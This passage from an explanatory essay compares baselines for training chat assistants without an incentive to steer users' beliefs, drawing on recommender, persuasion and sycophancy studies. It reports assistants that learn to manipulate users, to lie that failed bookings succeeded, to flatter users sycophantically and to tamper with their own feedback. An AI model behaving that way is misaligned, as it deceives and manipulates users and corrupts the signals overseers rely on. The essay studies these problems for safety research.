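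The paper's objection is that this objective does not reward improving people beyond the point they would have reached anyway. In the home-security example, suppose the assistant could also open with a reassuring message that scores 0.48 and leaves no users worried. That message followed by basic advice would score 0.48 + 0.70 = 1.18 with real users, slightly more than the 1.17 for the pair with a plain opening. But with worry fixed at the silent level of 0.2, the reassuring pair scores 1.12 and the plain pair 1.14, so the assistant learns the plain opening, which leaves one user in ten worried.

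Any baseline that ignores the assistant's real messages has this drawback. A silent baseline makes it worse, because training also fits the assistant's later messages to a person who got no help. This matters most where beneficial influence may be the main reason to build the system, as with the maths tutor and the paper's other example, therapy chatbots. Without therapy, a client who is afraid of flying would probably still be afraid months later. If this imagined, untreated client scores every message, a suggestion to book a short flight may score badly in every session, however much progress the real client has made.

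The natural-shifts objective can also lead a system to push people away from their natural course. In an example that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. Without encouragement, he never pursues the ambition and so never loses it. A system that scores its actions by the wishes of this unencouraged Derek scores highest by persuading the real Derek to become a poet, which makes him unhappy.

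A developer could forbid influence altogether by allowing only policies under which people change exactly as they would if the system did nothing. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is then the only optimal policy. A chat assistant that followed the rule strictly couldn't tell someone when their train leaves, because that person's beliefs would then differ from what they would have been if the assistant had stayed silent.

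The paper's own proposal allows influence if it is *unambiguously desirable*. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that a person in state $\theta$ would expect to give policy $\pi$. The policy qualifies if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

for every state $\theta$ that the person could reach. In other words, every version of the person must find the system at least as good as no system. The developer then chooses a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Inaction serves here only as a minimum standard. The developer needs to know how each version of the person would rate the system's absence, but doesn't need to know what they would have typed.

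The drawback is that inaction may be the only policy that qualifies. Bob the sceptic prefers inaction to any exposure, while Bob the conspiracy theorist prefers exposure, so only inaction satisfies the first without being worse than inaction for the second. The paper suggests that in such cases developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

In chat, this outcome might be common, because a long conversation can lead a person to many states of mind, and a reply fails if the person would prefer silence in any one of them. For the user with a cold who wants leftover antibiotics, an accurate correction could fail the test, because some reachable version of that user is certain that antibiotics cure colds and would prefer silence. For a user in crisis, however, the requirement may be too weak. Nearly every version of that person would prefer a mediocre reply to none, so passing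 the test would be little evidence that the reply was good.

The paper concedes that inaction is hard to define in practice, and recommends extra caution about influence in settings where defining it is hardest. Chat seems to be one of those settings, because silence could mean many things. Anyone running an experiment needs some stand-in for silence.

### A random recommender in place of no recommender

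In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how users' preferences would change "naturally", so they used a recommender that shows people random items. Ideally, they would have observed users who could see and consider all available content, but no such users exist. A random recommender at least removes the system's own choices, and they describe it as an approximation to having no recommender.

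Their experiment used simulated users, because nobody can observe real users' preferences directly. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. At each step, the recommender showed a selection of items and the user picked one, usually something close to their preference. The user's preference then moved towards whatever they thought would be convenient, given the items they had come to expect. The experimenters deliberately made users choose less randomly near 80° and 270°, where they were easier to keep engaged, so that the recommender would gain from shifting their preferences.

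A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement moved users' preferences away from where they started and gathered them in one region. A "myopic" recommender, trained only for immediate engagement, did the same to a lesser extent. Carroll and colleagues then trained both kinds again with two extra terms in the objective. One term measured how well the chosen items matched the user's starting preferences, and the other measured how well they matched the preferences the user would have had under the random recommender. The table shows the scores of all four recommenders.

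| Recommender | Engagement | Value under starting preferences | Value under random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with extra terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender had the highest engagement and the lowest sum, −1.09. The negative sum means that users who had seen random items would, on balance, have disliked what this recommender's users ended up choosing. Adding the extra terms reduced its engagement by about 30% and raised the sum to 16.05. When the experimenters trained the recommender on a learned model of the users instead of the simulated users themselves, the extra terms also raised the sum, from 3.36 to 15.52.

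The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks because the last recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The first term still rewards engagement under the user's actual preferences, so the recommender can gain by changing them, and the method is therefore not a path-specific objective. Even the two extra terms measure the value of items that the user picked after being influenced. The experiment is better evidence that a random baseline can detect unwanted shifts than that it removes the incentive to cause them.

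It also shows that a random policy isn't the same as no policy. Users of the random recommender drifted too, but towards the opposite region from users of the trained recommenders. Farquhar and colleagues used a uniformly random policy as one of three baselines in their recommender simulation. This baseline reduced the drift in preferences only marginally more than two cruder methods, so the choice of baseline mattered little there. But both simulations assume simple rules for how users change, so they aren't enough to show that the choice matters little in chat.

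A random policy is also much harder to define for a chat assistant than for a video recommender. A random selection of videos probably includes something worth watching, but a random string of words is gibberish, and a random answer from someone else's conversation is almost as confusing, so the user would react to the confusion. A better equivalent might be an assistant that chats pleasantly about something unrelated, which some persuasion experiments have used as a control.

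### Replacing the assistant's messages with "Acknowledged."

A message without content is easier to produce. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues took completed conversations between a language model and a simulated user, and replaced every assistant message except the last with the word "Acknowledged." They kept the user's messages unchanged and had the same model write its final answer again. They tested five models on conversations from 627 tasks, such as writing code or solving maths problems, in which the user revealed the requirements a few at a time.

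Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. On pass-or-fail tasks, the replacement turned 50.9% of failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of successful ones into failures. Because successes had originally outnumbered failures by more than two to one, the net gain was only 108 conversations out of 1,924. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, did worse overall.

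The benefit didn't come simply from giving the model less to read. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged." until it was as long as the message it replaced. Scores rose by 0.068, almost the same as the 0.069 for a single "Acknowledged."

Li and colleagues also replaced one assistant message at a time, letting the model rewrite everything it said afterwards. For this test they chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, replacing at least one message improved the result. Most individual replacements made no difference, however, and a message's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether replacing it mattered. Some of the improvements may be due to chance. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, 17 didn't come out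 the same way all three times.

The user's messages in this experiment come from the original conversation, in which the assistant had answered. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real user might have written something different after a different reply, and their results exclude any such change. The experiment therefore combines a silent assistant with a user who got answers, so it doesn't test a silent baseline in multi-turn chat. A path-specific objective with that baseline needs the reverse, an assistant that speaks and a user in the state they would be in if it had stayed silent.

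The experiment measures the effect of the assistant's earlier words on its own later work. That effect doesn't pass through the user, so a path-specific objective would keep it. The results suggest that it can be large in individual conversations. If a developer compared an ordinary conversation with one full of "Acknowledged.", some of the difference would come from the assistant confusing itself rather than from its influence on the user.

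The set-up also makes contentless replies look more workable than they are. The simulated users would reveal the next requirement whatever the assistant said, so "Acknowledged." was a tolerable reply. A real user who asks which lock to buy and gets "Acknowledged." will probably ask again or give up.

### People who did not have the conversation

Trials with real people can show what happens when the chat never takes place. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most used AI mainly for practical tasks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and had more in-person contact. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

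This suggests that users change when they don't have an assistant. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. If a developer treated loneliness as delicate and used absence as the baseline, the imagined user would be slightly less lonely than the real one, and the assistant would learn to write for that imagined user. Nobody knows whether skipping a single conversation has any such effect.

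The length of the absence and the person's history with AI seem to matter too. Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account longer, although the time they spent on it each day made no difference. People who give up AI for two weeks may therefore be a poor guide to people who never used it. Zhao and colleagues add that people new to AI will become harder to study as their numbers shrink. Their results are somewhat uncertain because a quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

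Experimenters also have to decide what the control group does instead of chatting. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to the companion chatbot Replika while the control group played word games such as Wordle. Word games are a reasonable comparison for people who chat to pass the time, but a strange one for a user who needed advice.

Persuasion trials show how much the measured influence of a conversation depends on the baseline. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change the political opinions of people in the UK. The control group had no persuasive conversation, and some other participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 percentage points, or 41%, more than a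 message it had written. These figures imply that the conversation moved opinions by about 10 points relative to no persuasion, but only about 3 relative to the message, which itself moved them by about 7.

For health advice, the gap between a conversation and a written message may be smaller. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial with 915 US adults who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. Each person received either no message, materials written by experts, a single AI-written message or a conversation with a chatbot. Both AI versions raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for the expert materials. The effects of the chatbot and the single message did not differ significantly, although participants spent about three minutes longer with the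 chatbot. If the single message were the baseline, the chatbot would appear to have had no influence on this intention.

The control group in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. This control resembles an assistant talking without an aim, since people talked to an AI but heard no arguments. Compared with them, people who talked to a persuasive AI moved 13.9 points closer to its position on average. The models and issues were different from those in the 2025 trials, so the two sets of results don't show whether a neutral chat is a better or worse control than no chat.

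The difference between the real user and the imagined one also shrinks with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A reward model that scores a conversation as soon as it ends would score it when this difference is largest.

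A developer could use control groups like these to estimate a baseline, for example by assuming that a user's baseline support for a policy equals the average among people who had no conversation about it. But an average is weak evidence of what a particular user would have believed, and a survey at the end doesn't show how beliefs would have changed from turn to turn. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and none had come with an urgent question that the control condition left unanswered.

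Outside a trial, people who don't talk to an assistant still encounter other persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the benefits of AI persuasion depend on what it replaces, since much existing political advocacy is itself selective or misleading. A voter who doesn't ask an assistant about an election might read a partisan leaflet instead. If the developer used this voter as the silent baseline, the assistant would learn to talk to people as though they believed the leaflet.

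## A fixed default model as the baseline

A silent baseline fails in chat largely because the imagined user has nothing to reply to. A developer can avoid this by having another assistant answer, most obviously an earlier model, frozen so that it no longer learns. During the new assistant's training, the frozen model talks to an imagined copy of the user, and the developer works out what state that user would be in. The developer then scores the new assistant's messages as if the real user were in that state.

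This is close to what Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled option, a "default trustworthy policy". They add that it works only if the designer can simulate the whole system well enough. The designer also has to decide which policy to trust.

A frozen model meets both conditions. It doesn't change as the new assistant learns, and as long as it sees only the imagined conversation, its messages don't depend on what the new assistant has just written.

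The default model also answers at every turn, so the counterfactual conversation can last as long as the real one. Someone who reports a break-in gets advice instead of a blank screen. The answers are fluent, so the imagined user doesn't react to gibberish or to "Acknowledged." If the model has already been released, its logs contain many real user replies, which may help estimate the imagined ones.

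The imagined user also gets ordinary help from the frozen model. If that model would have explained that antibiotics don't cure colds, the imagined user already knows this, and the new assistant has no reason to keep explaining it. In the home-security example, a frozen model that opens plainly would give the baseline of 0.1, which leads to the right advice.

### The reference model that developers already keep

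Developers who train models on human feedback usually keep a frozen model already. This *reference model* is typically a copy of the assistant from before reinforcement learning began. A common training objective is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the assistant's message and $r$ is the reward model's score. The fraction compares how likely the new model $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are to write that message, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the new model from drifting into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

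This penalty doesn't serve as a baseline because it compares the two models' texts, not their effects on users. Both models receive the same real conversation, including whatever the user wrote after the new assistant's earlier messages, and nobody estimates how the user would have felt after talking to the reference model.

Small differences in text can have large effects on a user. The reference model may be almost as likely to write that break-ins are rising in the user's area as that they are falling, so the penalty is nearly the same for both messages, although only the first is alarming. Turning a paragraph into a list might incur a larger penalty without changing the user's mood.

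The penalty also leaves the reward for steering in place. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to open plainly or alarmingly, and equally likely to follow with basic advice or the security package. All four pairs of messages then receive the same penalty, so the alarming opening followed by the package keeps the 0.06 lead it has under ordinary training. A path-specific objective would use the same frozen model differently, by having it talk to an imagined user and recording the state that user ends up in.

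### When the default model steers its users

This baseline's main fault is that it treats the default model's own influence as natural. Suppose the frozen model in the home-security example often mentions recent burglaries, which leaves 60% of its users worried. With worry fixed at $p$ = 0.6, basic advice scores 0.52 as the second message and the package scores 0.66. The pair that scores highest on the training objective is now a plain opening followed by the package, with a total of 0.50 + 0.66 = 1.16.

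As with the earlier baseline of 0.8, this pair scores only 0.86 with real users, who are mostly calm, while a plain opening followed by basic advice scores 1.17. The pair scores lower because the new assistant sells them a product suited to people whom the previous assistant had frightened.

Some flaws in the default model matter less. A default model that worried 30% of its users would still lead to the right advice, because 30% is below the 44% threshold. The developer needs to know how strongly the default model influences its users, and in which conversations.

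*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much, could cause the same problem. Imagine a user who has quarrelled with a friend and asks who was right. A sycophantic default model takes the user's side, so the imagined user becomes certain they were right. If people who feel certain give higher ratings to messages that agree with them, the new assistant learns to agree too.

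### Evidence that existing models influence their users

The simulated experiments by Williams and colleagues, now two years old, show how a developer could end up with such a default model. They used about 128,000 opening situations, covering therapy-like conversations, action advice, booking help and political questions. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of them, but it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training on user feedback.

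In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed but the user couldn't see this. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the experimenters used another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

A developer would presumably test a model before trusting it as a baseline, but the usual tests might not detect manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training mix improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data.

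These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so they are limited evidence about longer chats. When the experimenters tried conversations of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than in the shorter ones.

OpenAI released a model with a related fault the following year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that reached all users on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

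Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Three days later, the company began returning users to the previous version. If it had frozen the updated model as a baseline because of those test results, the imagined users would have been people whom a sycophantic assistant had flattered and provoked.

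The company's account describes how the model behaved but includes no measurements of how users changed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for such changes in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then had 800 people each discuss a conflict from their own lives with one of two assistants over eight turns. One assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. People who talked to the endorsing assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

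Both groups talked to an assistant, so some of this difference may come from the disapproving assistant. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. This makes it harder to build a default model that has no influence, since a model that declines to take sides may still encourage the user.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some discussed personal topics with this assistant and others with a sycophantic one. The sycophantic group ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Their preference for asking friends and family for advice, rather than the AI,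 was also weaker by 0.37 points. The two groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in time spent with other people.

These effects are small, but they involve reliance on the assistant, which a developer might well want to treat as delicate. They also show a limit of any baseline that starts within a single conversation. Someone who has used a sycophantic model for weeks has already been influenced by it, and changing the assistant's messages from today onwards doesn't remove that influence.

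A default model can also influence people without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and a chatbot showed them new examples. Only 5.9% of those who used an unmodified GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. The unmodified model also raised people's confidence about as much as an explicitly sycophantic one did. More people dropped out of the random condition, so the size of the gap is less certain.

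Their explanation is that an agreeable assistant picks examples that fit what the user already thinks. Suppose a user gives each possible rule $h$ a probability $p(h)$, guesses the rule $h^*$ and then sees an example $d$. A rational user updates by

$$p(h\mid d) \propto p(d\mid h)\,p(h).$$

This works well if the example comes from the true rule. If the assistant instead draws it from $p(d\mid h^*)$, the example only reflects the user's guess, but the user treats it as new evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that when users choose guesses in proportion to their probabilities, the exchange leaves the average belief unchanged. But each user becomes more confident in their own guess as the examples accumulate. A developer who checked a default model only for changes in average belief would miss this influence.

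One way to detect whether a sycophantic model steers its users is to measure the gap between the decisions of people who initially lean in opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, with about 1,500 people and 30 decision problems, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for a few minutes or went straight to their decision. The AI was about as sycophantic as the average commercial model, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning.

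Chatting nevertheless brought the two sides' choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. When the AI was instructed to be more sycophantic, its users' choices were about as far apart as those of people who hadn't chatted. The likely explanation is that the ordinary AI's useful information outweighed its flattery, since chatting with it also made people more accurate on problems with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four divisive political issues.

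These results suggest that a default model's influence depends on the subject and on how much useful information it gives. For an investment question, the imagined user may be better informed than one who got no reply, which favors this baseline. For a quarrel with a friend or a favorite theory, the imagined user may be too sure of themselves. The same frozen model could be a trustworthy baseline for some conversations and a poor one for others, so a developer would need to test it on each kind. None of these experiments trained an assistant against a default-model baseline, so the consequences for training are an inference.

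### Updating the baseline between releases

A default model that never changes will soon be outdated. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and says that in that time people began to use ChatGPT much more for deeply personal advice. A model frozen at the start might handle such conversations badly and would have no information about recent events. If medical guidance had since changed, the imagined user might have received the old advice, and the new assistant would learn to talk to people who believed it.

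The alternative is to make each release the baseline for the next. This is compatible with Farquhar and colleagues' conditions, because the baseline stays fixed during each training run. But small changes can then add up over several releases.

Suppose the original default model in the home-security example leaves 10% of users worried. Raters like vivid openings, so the first four releases leave 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of users worried. The fifth release uses the fourth as its baseline, so training fixes the share of worried users at 0.5. At that share, the package scores 0.60 and basic advice scores 0.55, so the assistant learns to sell the package, even though no release was rewarded for worrying anyone. With the original model as the baseline, the fifth release would still learn to give basic advice.

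However, keeping the original baseline wouldn't stop the worry from spreading, because a path-specific objective doesn't penalise side effects. If 60% of the fifth release's real users are worried, real users would rate the package 0.66 on average and basic advice only 0.52. Training with the original baseline would teach the assistant to give them basic advice, even though they like it less. The developer then has to decide whether to respond to the worries that earlier releases created or to treat users as though they had never acquired them.

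A developer could keep the original model for comparison even after replacing it as the baseline. Before promoting a new release, they could measure how worried its users are compared with users of the original model, not just users of the last release. OpenAI's return to the previous version worked because the sycophancy had increased sharply in one update. If the same change had been spread evenly over five updates, going back one version would have undone only a fifth of it.

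### Decoupled approval

If a developer updates the baseline more and more often, it eventually becomes the current version of the assistant. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to train an assistant against itself without bringing back the control incentive. One of the paper's motivating examples is a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is, and learns to change the user's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

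In this method, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the current policy. The agent carries out one, a supervisor rates the other, and the algorithm trains the policy only on that rating. In a chat, the assistant would write two messages, send one to the user, and learn from someone's rating of the message it didn't send. If the sent message puts the user in a generous mood, any resulting increase in the rating goes to the unsent message, whatever it says.

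The proof assumes that the action taken shifts every possible rating by the same amount. Let $k$ be the action the supervisor rates, $\delta(k)$ its true rating and $c$ the shift. The average training step is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\right] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(k)\right].$$

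The last term can be split this way because the algorithm draws the two actions independently. It equals zero because the action probabilities add up to one, so their gradients sum to zero. On average, then, the agent learns as though nobody had interfered with the ratings.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could falsify the feedback by pushing the blocks.

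| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Supervisor rates the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Supervisor rates a separate action (decoupled approval) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from the supervisor's ratings. They already accounted for long-term consequences, so the agent had no reason to plan ahead for chances to tamper. Rating a separate action reduced tampering further, to the level of an agent with secure feedback. In chat, such ratings would be harder to get, because the rater would have to judge how a conversation would have gone after a message the user never saw.

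The assumption about equal shifts is also doubtful in chat. Uesato and colleagues say that it fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which specifically raise the ratings of actions of the same kind. Flattery could be one, if receiving it makes people like it more. Suppose a plain message scores 0.6 and a flattering one scores 0.5, or 0.8 with a user who has just been flattered. Ordinary training rates the message the user received, so flattery always scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.6.

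With decoupled approval, the outcome depends on how often the assistant already flatters people. If it does so in a fraction $f$ of its messages, an unsent flattering message scores 0.5 + 0.3$f$ on average, which exceeds 0.6 when $f$ is above one third. An assistant that starts below that level learns to flatter less, and one that starts above it learns to flatter all the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. Commercial models endorse their users so often that a developer couldn't safely assume flattery is that rare.

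## A human helper as the baseline

If existing models flatter people too often to serve as a baseline, a developer could instead ask what would have happened if a competent, well-meaning person had answered. In the home-security example, suppose a police officer who advises householders answers plainly and leaves 10% of them worried. That gives a baseline of $p$ = 0.1, which, as in the earlier table, trains the assistant to open plainly and give basic advice.

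A human helper also meets Farquhar and colleagues' two conditions for a baseline, as long as the helper sees only the imagined conversation.

### The argument from accepted influence

The argument for this baseline has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People already live with influence from other people and mostly cope with it.
2. Society has norms for those who influence others as part of their work, such as doctors, teachers and sales staff.
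3. A competent, well-meaning person who follows those norms leaves others in an acceptable state of mind.
4. A developer may therefore use that state of mind as the baseline.

The first premise resembles Farquhar and colleagues' suggestion that political preferences may be stable because they "already withstand competitive pressures". But people may cope with these pressures partly because the pressures compete with each other. A voter hears conflicting views from a sister, a colleague and a newspaper, but someone who asks a chatbot about an embarrassing illness may not discuss it with anyone else.

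The norms in the second premise are real, but they mostly govern how people behave rather than the state of mind they produce in others. A surgeon has to explain the risks of an operation, even if the patient goes home terrified. A salesperson may make someone want an alarm they had never thought of buying, as long as the pitch is honest. These norms also work partly because people can complain about a helper, sue them or go elsewhere, and none of this is possible with an imagined helper.

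People may also object to influence from a machine that they would accept from a person. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change, not whether people see the outreach as legitimate.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion protects users less than it seems to. The baseline affects only the score, so an assistant with no incentive to steer users could still influence them more than a human helper would, just by writing more.

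The argument for a human helper is stronger as a comparison with the other baselines. A decent adviser would answer a user in crisis. Judging by Cheng and colleagues' comparison of models with humans, the adviser would probably also flatter people less than a commercial model does.

### Which human

The user with a cold who wants to take leftover antibiotics could have asked several people. A pharmacist would explain that antibiotics don't work on colds, while a friend might offer their own tablets. At two in the morning, the user might have nobody to ask.

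If the developer chooses the pharmacist and holds the user's beliefs at the baseline, the imagined user understands the point after one message. If the assistant explains it badly, its later messages are still scored as if the user had understood, so it may move on to cough remedies while the real user takes the antibiotics. A helper who explains things much better than the assistant can therefore be a poor baseline. With the friend as the baseline, the assistant may lecture people who have already accepted the point.

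The helper the user could actually have reached is the closest baseline to what would have happened without AI, but it depends on the user's circumstances. If the user's sister is a doctor, the imagined helper would be well informed, while a user with nobody to ask would get the silent baseline again.

Averaging over helpers doesn't avoid the choice. If half the helpers in the home-security example are police officers who leave 10% of people worried, and the other half are alarm sellers who leave 80% worried, the average is 45%. The package then scores 0.57 and basic advice scores 0.565, so the assistant learns to sell the package.

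Even helpers with the same job and aim use different strategies. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026), presented at the SIGDIAL conference on dialogue research, uses a simulated wildfire in which an operator tries to persuade residents to leave. In earlier experiments, people played the operator and experimenters played the residents, and the reported acceptance rate was 85%.

Zhang and colleagues used those conversations to build five operator policies, each combining a persuasion strategy with examples for a language model to follow. The policy based on conversations with an anxious babysitter acknowledges the person's concern before giving directions. The policy for a man absorbed in his work compares what he would lose by staying with what he would lose by leaving. Because the policies correspond to five residents, not five operators, they are better evidence that operators adapt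 to the listener than that operators differ from one another. Either way, "what a human would have said" covers several policies, and the developer has to choose among them or model how a person would choose.

In simulation, 92% of residents agreed to leave when a learned selector picked one of the five policies at each turn, but only 51% did when the operator kept to a policy that didn't suit the resident. These figures depend heavily on the simulator, though. In an earlier version, the selector did worse than two simpler methods, although it did slightly better than both when people played the residents.

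Human operators could also make promises that language models often failed to make. Human operators persuaded one resident, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, in 27 of 29 conversations, and language models persuaded him in 9 of 18. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a human operator promised to send a van and the driver agreed to leave, while a language model told him that no vehicle was available. Across the four residents in this comparison, the success rates were 89% for human operators and 72% for language models. The comparison wasn't randomised, and different people played the residents.

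If a developer used such an operator as the baseline, the assistant would learn to write for someone reassured by the promise of a van, even if the assistant couldn't send one. To avoid this, the developer would have to imagine a helper who could do only what the assistant can do.

### How far humans and AI move people

Older trials suggest that the choice between a human and an AI baseline might not matter much for persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between language models and people (a standardised effect of 0.02). The results varied widely, and the models, which ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are all old now.

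Some trials have nevertheless found AI more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade. For one of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned it when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. That answer was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9%. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the overall difference from humans was not significant.

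When promoting wrong answers, the human persuaders lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 7.8 points and Claude lowered it by 15.1 points, compared with people who took the quiz alone.

Quiz takers' trust in Claude and in the human persuaders also changed differently over the ten questions. Claude's lead over the humans began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. After Claude tried to mislead quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no significant drop after the same experience with a human. This suggests that with a human baseline, the imagined user in a long chat could still trust the human helper after the real user had stopped trusting the assistant.

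In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several groups of people who tried to change participants' opinions on UK policies by text. The table shows how far each group moved opinions relative to a neutral chat.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 |
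| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 9.7 |

AI moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders, by between 4.1 and 8.2 points. In a separate test, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. A persuader's group seems to matter more than the individual, since persuaders within the same group typically differed by less than a point.

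Much of AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The imagined user would therefore have read only about a fifth as much text per message as the real one. If the developer holds the user's knowledge at that level, the assistant may learn to repeat what it has already explained. The developer could instead imagine a helper who writes 300 words in a second, but no such person has ever existed, so nobody has had a chance to get used to their influence.

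All these persuaders were strangers trying to influence people, and most could earn a bonus for succeeding, so the trials don't measure how much influence a well-meaning adviser would have. An adviser might have less because they aren't trying to persuade anyone, or more if people trust them, as patients trust a family doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know.

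### Human words, and knowing that a human wrote them

The participants in these two trials didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. Outside experiments, people usually know, so replacing a chatbot with a human helper changes both the messages and the user's belief about who wrote them. Let $Z(w, b)$ be the user's state after $w$ writes the messages and the user believes that $b$ wrote them. A developer could use $Z(\text{human}, \text{human})$ or $Z(\text{human}, \text{AI})$ as the baseline.

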